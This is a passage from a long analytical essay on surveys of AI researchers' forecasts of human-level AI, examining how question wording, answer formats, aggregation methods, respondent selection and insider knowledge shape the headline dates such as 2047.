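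A change in respondents' backgrounds might also explain some of the 13-year fall. In 2023, people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so even replacing a sample educated entirely elsewhere with one educated entirely in Asia would not produce the whole fall. The gap was much wider in 2016, when Asian respondents expected HLMI in 30 years and North Americans in 74. If it was still wide in 2022, a change of mix could have had a larger effect. The check on venues is somewhat reassuring, since AAAI and IJCAI attract many authors from China.

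Newcomers to the field are harder to rule out as an explanation. Half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, so many had started after the first ESPAI. But turnover can explain only part of the change in the fourteen months since the previous survey. Suppose that half of the 2023 respondents were new since then, which is surely too many, and that the other half still gave 2060 on average. The newcomers would have needed an average date of about 2034 to bring the overall figure down to 2047. (The headline year isn't quite a simple average of people's dates, but this estimate is roughly right.) A gap of 26 years between two halves of the same field seems implausible.

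Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The FAOL forecast fell by 48 years between the two surveys, and Grace and colleagues tested that change among the respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities. If opinion had not moved, a difference that large would have occurred about once in 190 tries. The HLMI result also does not depend on one version of the question. Respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities have always produced later dates, but in 2023 even their 50% point was 34 years away, closer than the combined forecast from 2022.

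So the field's opinion probably did shift, and the shift looks more uniform when measured by how long respondents expected to wait:

| Forecast | Wait in 2022 | Wait in 2023 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 7 years | 4 years | 43% |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 38 years | 24 years | 37% |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 142 years | 93 years | 35% |

These dates moved earlier by 2, 13 and 48 years. In each case, the time remaining fell by somewhat more than a third, though the 43% is rough because it comes from small whole numbers. It is as if the respondents had decided that AI was moving about one and a half times as fast as the 2022 respondents had thought, and had shortened all their forecasts to match. If so, the 48-year fall for FAOL is no bigger a change of view than the other two.

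Forecasts for narrower tasks moved less. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in both years. The expected date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average change was one year earlier. Because fourteen months had passed between the surveys, the average wait shortened by a little over two years, or about a quarter for a task that had been eight years away. The chatbots may have changed researchers' idea of how general a single system could be more than their idea of when any particular task would become feasible, but the survey results can't confirm this.

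### What happens when researchers ask the same people again?

Even if the field's opinion shifted, many individual researchers may not have changed their forecasts by 13 years. Checking this requires surveying the same people again. Zhang's team did so in 2019, when it asked respondents from the 2016 ESPAI about HLMI a second time.

Among researchers who took part in both surveys, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2062 when they were asked in 2016, and in 2076 when they were asked again in 2019. Their date moved 14 years later despite three years of fast progress, including the first large language models. The researchers whom Zhang's team contacted for the first time gave about the same date as the 2016 sample. The group that took part twice was small, and the change was not statistically significant, so its members may not really have become more sceptical.

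The panel's date moved about as far as the ESPAI date did between 2022 and 2023, but in the opposite direction and for no apparent reason. This suggests that many researchers don't have a settled date for AGI, but work one out when asked and might well give a different one on another day. In a small group, these changes can move the combined forecast by more than a decade. In a sample of hundreds they should mostly cancel out, so the 2023 fall deserves more trust than the 2019 rise, even though AI Impacts compared answers from different people.

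The 2019 panel can't show how individuals reacted to ChatGPT, which came out three years later. Surveying the same people in both 2022 and 2023 would have shown this. LEAP's standing panel can now track such changes, but it started too late to measure the reaction to ChatGPT.

### The surveys since 2023, and the lag in publication

AI Impacts ran the fourth ESPAI, with 1,580 respondents, in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey was larger. The title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that researchers' forecasts had again moved earlier.

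At least one forecast in the newer AI Impacts survey shows no sign of having moved earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. The combined forecast in the 2023 survey was 2050, 27 years away. A median and a combined forecast aren't quite comparable, so the four-year difference may mean nothing. In the same month that AI Impacts published the results, OpenAI released an AI solution to one of those problems.

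Every survey has some delay, though 21 months is long even for this field. Zhang's results took more than two years to appear. The 2023 ESPAI came out as a preprint within three months, in January 2024, and in a journal in 2025, so readers of the journal version may think its forecasts were made in 2025. Reviews add a further delay. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still gave 2047 as AI researchers' date, two and a half years after the respondents had filled in the questionnaire.

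Faster surveys reduce the problem but don't remove it. LEAP's organisers opened a round of questions on 20 April 2026, including one about the length of software task that AI models will be able to complete by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR added a new model to the relevant benchmark on 8 May, before the round had closed. Presumably only some panellists had answered by then.

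*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a more recent survey of AI researchers on 7 November 2026. The survey's headline result was that more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This does not show when they expect AGI, since people can want a slowdown whether they expect AGI in five years or in thirty.

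Anyone who uses the 2047 figure in late 2026 should therefore adjust it. The 2023 forecast gave a somewhat under 10% chance that HLMI would arrive by now, and it has not. Removing that portion and rescaling the rest, as in the earlier example of the expert whose median year passed, moves the 50% point two or three years later, to about 2050. Progress in AI since October 2023 is a reason to move the date earlier, probably by much more, given how far researchers moved their forecasts after the fourteen months in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

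## How far do the wording and the statistics decide the answer?

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked about human-level AI in two ways, and its headline date would have been very different if AI Impacts had led with the other question. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 2047, the headline result, but did not reach 50% for full automation of labor until 2116. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the two questions, so the 69-year gap can't come from a difference in who answered.

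### Every task or every occupation

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines do better and more cheaply than people | Every task | Every occupation |
| Whether the machines must exist | Machines "can accomplish" the work | Machines "could be built" to do it |
| Instruction about disruption | Assume science continues without major disruption | None |
| Questions just before it | None about occupations | Dates for particular occupations |
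| Respondents in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| Year of 10% chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| Year of 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap recurs across surveys, at 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the 2016 versions of the two questions as logically equivalent. If anything, FAOL should come a little earlier. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, and FAOL only requires that someone could build such machines. A consistent person could give both the same date but could not put FAOL decades later.

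Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they point to the instruction about disruption as one possible cause. FAOL respondents could allow for a war or a ban on AI research, while HLMI respondents had to ignore such disruptions. Around 2050, the HLMI curve stands at just over 50% and the FAOL curve at just under 20%. For the instruction to explain the whole gap, FAOL respondents would have to see about a 60% chance of a disruption serious enough to delay automation past mid-century, which seems far too high.

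The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated when that would happen. Unlike the HLMI respondents, they had just been prompted to think about one of the hardest jobs to automate, and they could not give FAOL an earlier date without contradicting themselves.

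The 2016 results suggest that this is only part of the story. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, respondents who had studied in North America expected HLMI in 74 years but the automation of AI research alone in 124. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. AI researcher is a single occupation, and in the 2023 questionnaire it came before the request to name a very late one. If the order was the same in 2016, respondents were already giving much later dates before anyone asked them to think of the hardest job. (The Asian group also expected machines to take over all occupations in 104 years, five years before they took over AI research, which is one of those occupations.)

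The word "occupation" itself probably affects the answers. People may picture a task as a short, self-contained piece of work, like an item on a benchmark, and an occupation as years of responsibility for things that no one has written down. If so, many HLMI respondents had something easier in mind than the definition's "every task". Other respondents may have misread FAOL, as Sarma and colleagues did, and pictured people actually losing their jobs.

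These explanations are all more plausible if respondents had no settled date in mind before the survey. Someone who had thought hard about when machines will outdo people at everything would give much the same answer whichever noun was in the question. The 2019 panel's unexplained 14-year shift also suggests that many researchers have no settled date. Adamczewski (2024) notes in a reanalysis of the 2023 data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, that a purist might call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree.

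### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The forecast date also depends on which of ESPAI's two answer formats respondents received. In 2023, the HLMI forecast reached 50% after 17 years among respondents who gave years for set probabilities, and after 34 years among those who gave probabilities for set years. Both formats mark points on the same curve, so they should give the same result.

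Respondents who supplied years also gave shorter timelines than those who supplied probabilities on every forecasting question in the 2016 survey, and in the pilot studies before it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found the same effect in 2019, when respondents who supplied years gave timelines 57% shorter. In a regression that included the question format and facts about each researcher, such as where they had studied, only the format significantly predicted the researcher's date.

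Adamczewski published the raw answers from 2023, before any curve fitting. Together, the two wordings and the two formats give four versions of what is nearly the same question. For each version, the table shows the median chance that machines would reach the milestone within 20 years, or by 2043:

| | Respondents supplied years | Respondents supplied probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% | 30% |
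| FAOL | Under 10% | 2% |

The answers ranged from a 2% to a 50% chance, though all four groups came from the same pool of researchers and answered in the same month.

No one has established why the two formats produce different answers. One plausible reason is that the given years act as anchors. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may take them as the natural range for the event and spread low, middling and higher probabilities across them. The median HLMI answers were 10%, 30% and 50%. A respondent who has to name the year of a 10% chance starts from the present and works outwards. The median answers in this format were 5 years for 10%, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%. The format that asks for probabilities is also easier for doubters, who can enter 0% three times, whereas the other format makes them name a year however unlikely they think the event is.

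*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found no clear guidance on which format leads to more accurate forecasts, so its combined forecast averages the two. AI Impacts has done the same ever since. Averaging is a reasonable way to handle this uncertainty, but it means the headline forecast of 2047 lies between the two groups' answers.

Grace and colleagues also made a third estimate without asking respondents for a date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. If someone had worked on computer vision for five years and thought it had covered a fifth of the distance, it would need another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL, which is some reason to trust the HLMI answers more. But each projection covers one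 area of research, and the slowest area would determine when machines could do everything. The calculation also ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

Wording can have even larger effects on people with less background. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question gave the odds of other rare events as examples. AI researchers are used to working with numbers and may be less suggestible, but the HLMI and FAOL results show that wording affects them too.

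### Different tests for AGI

HLMI and FAOL differ by accident, since AI Impacts meant them as two views of one event. Other studies define AGI differently on purpose. LEAP's test and HLMI differ on nearly every point:

| | LEAP's AGI | HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Mainly non-physical occupations | All work, including physical |
| Share of tasks | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each occupation | 100% |
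| Standard to beat | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Human workers |
| Cost | Up to five times that of human labour | Less than human labour |
| Availability | On the market | Feasible |
| Who decides that it has arrived | A majority of LEAP's panellists | Not specified |

A system that did accountancy, law and every other desk job better than nine in ten professionals, but at three times their cost, would meet LEAP's test. It would not count as HLMI, because it would be too expensive and couldn't do physical work such as fixing a boiler. A machine that could do everything but was never used outside the laboratory might count as HLMI but would not meet LEAP's test.

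LEAP's experts gave a later date than the ESPAI respondents, although LEAP's test looks easier overall and so should be met sooner. Their median in spring 2026 was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century, while the ESPAI respondents had given 2047 for HLMI two and a half years earlier. The two studies asked different people in different years and combined their answers differently, and any of these differences could outweigh the effect of the definition. To measure that effect, researchers have to ask the same people about several definitions, as Gruetzemacher's team did with its 90% and 99% thresholds, which gave dates 25 years apart.

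Summaries can blur even careful definitions. In a footnote to its 2026 results, the Forecasting Research Institute describes LEAP's test as exceeding "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The question itself only requires beating the 90th percentile, a level that one in ten professionals already reaches.

Some forecasts don't define AGI. Each edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with predictions for the following year. The last of the nine in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is simply "AGI 2027." It has no probability, so it is far from an elicited forecast. But Benaich's team grades its past predictions in public, which few forecasters do, and under its grading rules every prediction should have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline" (State of AI Report, 2026). "AGI 2027"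 has a deadline but no threshold, and people use "AGI" for many different events.

Suppose that in autumn 2027 a system outperforms typical professionals in most desk jobs but can't do manual work. It might pass Müller and Bostrom's test, which only requires a system to do most professions as well as a typical person. It could pass or fail LEAP's, depending on how it compares with the best professionals and what it costs. It would not be HLMI, because it can't do manual work. Graders who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about whether a forecast of "AGI 2027" was correct, depending on which definition they used.

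Two predictions from 2025 illustrate how a numerical threshold makes a prediction easier to grade. The first was that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents, and that spending on advertising to those agents would reach $5 billion. The State of AI Report found neither figure established and recorded a miss. The second was that AI agents would make "a meaningful scientific discovery" from start to finish. Several groups reported discoveries, but people disagreed about how significant they were, and the prediction was graded a partial hit.

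Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on the prediction, concludes that nobody can grade it. Lee also gives the best case for leaving AGI undefined. Experts don't agree on what AGI is, and the choice of definition largely determines the date, so it may be more honest not to choose one. This is a good argument against relying on a single definition. A forecaster who accepts it could give separate probabilities for two or three definitions, and readers could then check each one.

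### The LEAP scenario question

Precise wording does not help if the organisers then report the answers as if they had asked a different question. This happened with the first round of LEAP, in summer 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. That November, the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

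The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The answers were therefore predicted shares of votes, not the chance of each scenario happening. As one critic pointed out in the comments on the announcement, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote isn't giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

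Yarrow Bouchard, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem, and a pseudonymous blogger worked through the arithmetic. That blogger, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

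The institute asked the last of these, described the second in a footnote, and reported the results as if it had asked the first.

The same expert can give very different answers depending on the wording. An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect the panel to pick "rapid" 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. To work out the share of votes, titotal imagines a panel of 57 in which 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 would if it were not. The institute scores answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer is the average of 49 and 13, weighted by the 23% and 77% chances. This is about 21 people, or 37% of the panel (titotal gives 35%).

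The published figure of 23% could reflect very different beliefs about the chance of rapid progress. If an expert with titotal's assumptions about the panel answers 23%, they must think rapid progress has almost no chance, because 13 votes out of 57 is already 23%. If an expert instead thinks the panel will be slow to admit that progress was rapid, with 60% choosing "rapid" if it was and 5% if it wasn't, the same answer implies about a 33% chance of rapid progress. Many respondents probably skipped this calculation and just gave their own probability of rapid progress. At least one, a superforecaster, later said that he had misread the question in this way. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, so respondents could easily have lost track of the exact question.

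The institute corrected its report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger also argued that asking about the panel separates a stubborn expert's own views from what their peers will conclude. He thought the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report.

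The case for scoreable questions is strong, but the institute could also have asked a direct question. It could have followed titotal's recommendation to ask one question about the chance of each scenario and one or two about the panel's verdict. LEAP's later AGI question is better because it asks for the probability that most panellists will agree that AGI exists. But an expert's answer still combines a view about AI with a view about the panel.

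Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was already quite ambitious. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, with occasional human help. The median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, though its criteria were somewhat stricter. Respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option, and calling that much progress "slow" may have raised their idea of what was normal. The institute's researchers replied that the slow scenario would still be the best match for anything slower, which addresses the missing option but not the possible anchoring.

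### From three answers to one curve

The gamma curve that ESPAI's analysts fit to each respondent's three points gives the probability that the event has happened within t years:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, from x = 0 to t/θ

The shape, k, controls how the curve bends, and the scale, θ, stretches it over more or fewer years. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The software searches for the values of k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the respondent's three probabilities and the curve's.

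Among people who supplied years, the median answers were a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 gives about 10%, 50% and 88% at those years, so it fits almost perfectly. Other answers fit badly. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The curve therefore reduces the chance of a later arrival from 10% to 0.02%. Squared error counts this as a miss of only ten percentage points, which is outweighed by a close fit at the other two points. Respondents never saw their curves, so they couldn't object.

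ESPAI's analysts then combine the curves by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The three experts' odds are 9, 0.25 and 0.111, which multiply to 0.25. The cube root of that is 0.63, which corresponds to a probability of about 39%.

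In this example the mean and the geometric mean of odds nearly agree, but that is a coincidence, as small changes to the most extreme answers show:

| Three experts' probabilities | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 20%, 10% | 40% | 20% | 39% |
| 90%, 20%, 0.1% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| 99%, 20%, 10% | 43% | 20% | 58% |

Neither change affects the median, and the mean barely moves. The geometric mean of odds changes a lot because it does not discount extreme answers. An expert who gives 0.1% instead of 10% is claiming to know much more. The combined forecast should reflect that claim if it is justified, but the forecast gets much worse if the expert is merely overconfident, as experts often are.

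Choosing how to average the answers is easier in ESPAI because so many people gave 0% or 100%. A single 0% brings the geometric mean of odds down to zero, and a 0% together with a 100% leaves it undefined. Adamczewski tried capping the extreme answers first, but the result then depended heavily on the cap.

Averaging years instead of probabilities works even worse. Among people who gave years, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For FAOL the median was 70 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000.

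For early years, the mean of respondents' probabilities is higher than the median, because most respondents give low probabilities and a minority give high ones. Among people asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years, the mean was 18% and the median 10%. For FAOL within 20 years, the figures were 12% and 2%. For distant years, the mean is lower than the median, because most respondents are nearly certain the milestone will have been reached and a minority of doubters lower the mean. The mean therefore gives a flatter curve, with more probability on both very early and very late dates. ESPAI's forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 depends heavily on the respondents who expected it soonest.

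Zhang's team used another method, drawing a single curve from the median of everyone's k and the median of everyone's θ. They chose it over the method in their published plan because earlier research had found it more accurate and less sensitive to outliers, and they ran the original method as a check. The new method gave a steeper curve than the original, but the 50% year hardly changed. Applying the new method to the 2016 ESPAI data moved the HLMI date from 2061 to 2058.

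### Which choices matter most?

Adamczewski changed three things about the calculation at once. He replaced the gamma distribution with a flexible curve that passes exactly through all three points, used the median instead of the mean, and pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. The first two rows below use the original method, and the third uses his:

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
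|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method puts FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The type of curve made hardly any difference. Some of the gamma fits were poor, but most were acceptable, and the errors in the rest largely averaged out. Switching from the mean to the median mattered much more, but mainly for the early and late parts of the forecast. When he kept the two questions separate, his method gave nearly the same 50% years as the original.

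The move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from pooling the two questions, so the largest change in a statistical reanalysis came from the wording. Using the median affects the range between the 20% and 80% years, which is 79 years for HLMI alone and 55 years for the pooled forecast, even though pooling added a second group that disagreed sharply with the first. A reader could easily take the narrower range to mean that experts are more certain.

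Adamczewski argues for pooling partly because of how people use the results. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. If readers will remember only one date, he would prefer one that reflects both questions. He also points out that AI Impacts already averages the two answer formats, so it can't object in principle to averaging across framings.

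Both points are fair, but 2073 is a strange date to remember. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of FAOL respondents gives a probability near zero and another gives one near 100%. Averaging their answers with the HLMI answers produces a date that few people in either group may believe. Weighting the two questions equally is also a choice, since more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in pooling and very low confidence that the median is an improvement. Giving the HLMI and FAOL dates separately takes one more sentence and shows readers that the experts' answer depends on which question they are asked.

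Adamczewski's most useful change may be the simplest: he shows how far the respondents disagree. The published graphs shade only the narrow confidence interval around the average curve, while he shades the middle half of the individual curves. In his pooled forecast, that half runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance for 2048, with a quarter of the curves below that range and a quarter above it. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

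### What survives

Comparisons that hold the wording and method fixed are much more reliable than the dates themselves. AI Impacts used the same definitions in 2022 and 2023, so any bias in the HLMI question should have affected both years about equally. The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL both moved earlier between the two surveys. Among people who supplied years, a change as large as the one for HLMI would occur by chance about one time in 10,000. Differences between groups who answered the same question are also fairly reliable, such as the earlier HLMI dates from respondents who had studied in Asia.

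Every method of combining the experts' answers also leaves the forecast uncertain, spread over many decades, and none implies that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is imminent or impossible. Respondents disagreed even on the version of the question that produced the latest dates, which asked for the probability of full automation of labor (FAOL) within a given number of years. The median chance within 50 years was 10%, but at least 15% of respondents put it at 60% or more.

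The forecasts don't support a single arrival year. The answer format alone moves the 50% date for HLMI between 2040 and 2057, and changing "task" to "occupation" moves it into the next century. Since HLMI implies FAOL, the two forecasts can't both be accurate, and Grace and colleagues treat the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts in general. Anyone who quotes 2047 should therefore at least say which question was asked. AI Impacts also used both answer formats for its narrower milestones, so as those dates pass, analysts will be able to check which format produced more accurate forecasts.

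## Which experts answer, and are they the right people to ask?

Even if everyone had read AI Impacts' questions in the same way, the results would depend on who replied and what they knew. Someone who forecasts AGI needs to know how AI systems work and where they fail. They also need to know how fields and economies develop, such as how long investment usually keeps growing or how often a promising line of research stalls. Finally, they need practice in assigning probabilities to their beliefs, which weather forecasters get every day and most AI researchers never get.

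A paper at a leading conference is evidence only of technical knowledge. Grace and colleagues admit that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, social scientists at University College London who ran a rival survey, object more strongly. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they argue that ESPAI wrongly treats researchers as if their position gave them special knowledge of the future. They cite work in the sociology of technology on the "certainty trough", which predicts that people closest to a technology will be less sure about it than people one step removed. If that prediction is right, a researcher's very wide range of dates may be a sign of knowledge.

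*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that neither seniority nor citation count predicted a respondent's date for HLMI in the 2016 ESPAI. This is rough evidence that technical knowledge does little to help forecast the date, since senior and highly cited researchers should otherwise have answered differently from beginners. Field of expertise also made little difference. Toby Walsh asked other experts an almost identical question in 2017, and the median answer was 2065 for roboticists and 2061 for AI experts, compared with 2057 for ESPAI's machine-learning researchers.

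Researchers can still see obstacles that outsiders miss. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how much halving each of five inputs would have slowed AI progress over the previous decade. Respondents thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed it most, but that less data, funding, research effort or algorithmic progress would also have slowed it a lot. This is a reason for caution about projecting AGI's arrival from computing power alone, though so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

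Technical knowledge alone could make an expert's forecast too late or too early. A researcher who spends all day on a model's failures may underestimate how soon AGI will arrive, while one who has never thought about electricity supply or export controls may expect it too soon.

### Who replies

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey, which isn't unusual. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and implies a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A low response rate skews the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, which is called non-response bias.

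The organisers took several precautions against non-response bias. Their invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people worried about AI had no special reason to open it. They sent many reminders and paid respondents about $50 each, which should have drawn in people with no strong feelings. They also looked up public details of many researchers who hadn't replied, to compare them with those who had.

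Women were only 66% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and people with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely. Neither gap could change the average HLMI date much. If half of the researchers invited had studied in Asia, they would make up 42% of respondents, eight points too few. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so correcting the shortfall would move the average date forward by less than a year. Women were only about a tenth of those invited, so the effect would be similarly small even if their forecasts differed from men's by 20 years.

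Differences of opinion between respondents and non-respondents are harder to check, because nobody can look up when a non-respondent expects AGI. Suppose half of respondents expected HLMI before 2047, and people who expected it that early were one and a half times as likely to reply as the others. Response rates differ by roughly that much between men and women. Only 40% of everyone invited would then expect HLMI before 2047. A bias of that size would make the published date too early, but it wouldn't mean that the field as a whole dismissed the possibility of HLMI by then.

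AI Impacts has some evidence against a large bias, but most of it concerns whether people who fear AI were more likely to respond. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The median chance given for human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, both among respondents who had thought little about the subject and among all respondents. The vague invitation also hides the topic of risk better than that of timing. A researcher who thinks all talk about the future of AI is silly can tell from the invitation that they wouldn't want to take the survey.

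Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the 2023 survey invitation. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she says she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She guesses that the people who do reply are more junior. She may be right, but seniority didn't predict the dates respondents gave in 2016, so this probably didn't shift the forecast.

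O'Donovan's team had a larger sample and a lower response rate. In summer 2024 they emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors and offered no payment. The questionnaire was started by 7,595 people, which matches the team's reported response rate of 7.6%, and finished by 5,318. The team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts uses the 4.3% figure when it compares the survey with its own.

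O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable, not when it will arrive, and didn't define the term. Among respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. People can deny that AGI is inevitable and still expect it, but some of the 24% presumably think it may never come. ESPAI's fitted curves assign no probability to that outcome, so the later parts of the forecast will be too confident.

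### Differences between regions

The most striking gap between subgroups in any of these surveys is the one between respondents from Asia and North America in 2016. By country, the median wait for HLMI was 28 years among respondents from China and 76 among those from the United States. The table compares the two regions on several questions from that survey, in years from 2016 to a 50% chance:

| What machines must do better and more cheaply | North America | Asia |
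|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson's job | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon's job | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher's job | 124 | 109 |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 169 | 104 |
| Every task (HLMI) | 74 | 30 |

The two groups almost agreed about truck drivers and were fairly close, in relative terms, on AI research, their own job. They differed most on HLMI, the broadest question. They had published at the same conferences and presumably read many of the same papers, so differences in technical knowledge probably aren't the cause. They could have had different attitudes to technology or interpreted "every task" differently. The survey recorded where people took their first degree, and many of the Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia by 2016, so their surroundings at the time can't explain all of the difference.

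By 2023 the gap had narrowed to 11 years. None of this makes the direction of the error clear, since nobody knows which region's experts were right.

### People who chose to work on AGI

Attendees of AGI conferences have relevant expertise, but they may also expect AGI sooner than other experts do. Most of the 21 people questioned at the AGI-09 conference were active AI researchers, and all had thought about AGI before, but AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) says they were probably "highly selected for being optimistic" about timing. Consistent with this, the AGI conference attendees whom Müller and Bostrom questioned gave a median date ten years earlier than the 100 most cited AI authors did.

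The AGI specialists surveyed at AGI-09 didn't foresee the route to AGI either. A strong majority expected the decisive contribution to come from "integrative designs", which combine several techniques, rather than from any single one. Most of the progress since then has come from one technique, neural networks, on a scale few people imagined in 2009.

AI safety researchers are also more inclined than academics and engineers to think that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. In the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), their agreement with this statement averaged 3.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for engineers. Safety researchers may have thought harder about the question, or they may have gone into safety because they already believed AGI was close.

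A weaker version of the same selection bias affects every survey of AI researchers, since few people spend a career on a problem they consider hopeless. This bias should make the researchers' forecasts somewhat too early.

### Inside the companies

Surveys that find people through their publications mostly reach academics. In the 2016 ESPAI, 82% of respondents worked in academia, and 77% of O'Donovan's respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Staff at AI companies can see models that nobody outside has used. If those models are well ahead of the public ones, a mostly academic sample will give dates that are too late.

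Academics who answer surveys lack the kind of internal data that METR, an independent evaluator, was able to study at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its staff, and published its report on 5 November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR found that the combined test score of Anthropic's internal models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. It also concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but the public report omits the supporting evidence, so readers can't check that conclusion.

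Insiders also have reasons to exaggerate. Bold claims help a company raise money and recruit, and many employees own shares in it. These incentives should make company heads' forecasts too early, although Todd found that their recent ones had been only slightly too optimistic. Some of their staff worry about hype. In O'Donovan's survey, 7% of respondents who worked in firms named it as their main worry about AI, against 4% of those in universities and research organisations. Academics have their own interests too. If AGI requires only more computing power, researchers who can't afford that power matter less, so some may be slow to accept the idea.

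News reports have made the disagreement between company heads and other experts look more precise than it is. Gizmodo's *Big Tech says superintelligent AI is in sight. The average expert disagrees* reported that LEAP's experts gave the tech leaders' timeline only a 23% chance, a figure the Forecasting Research Institute later corrected.

### Would scaling be enough?

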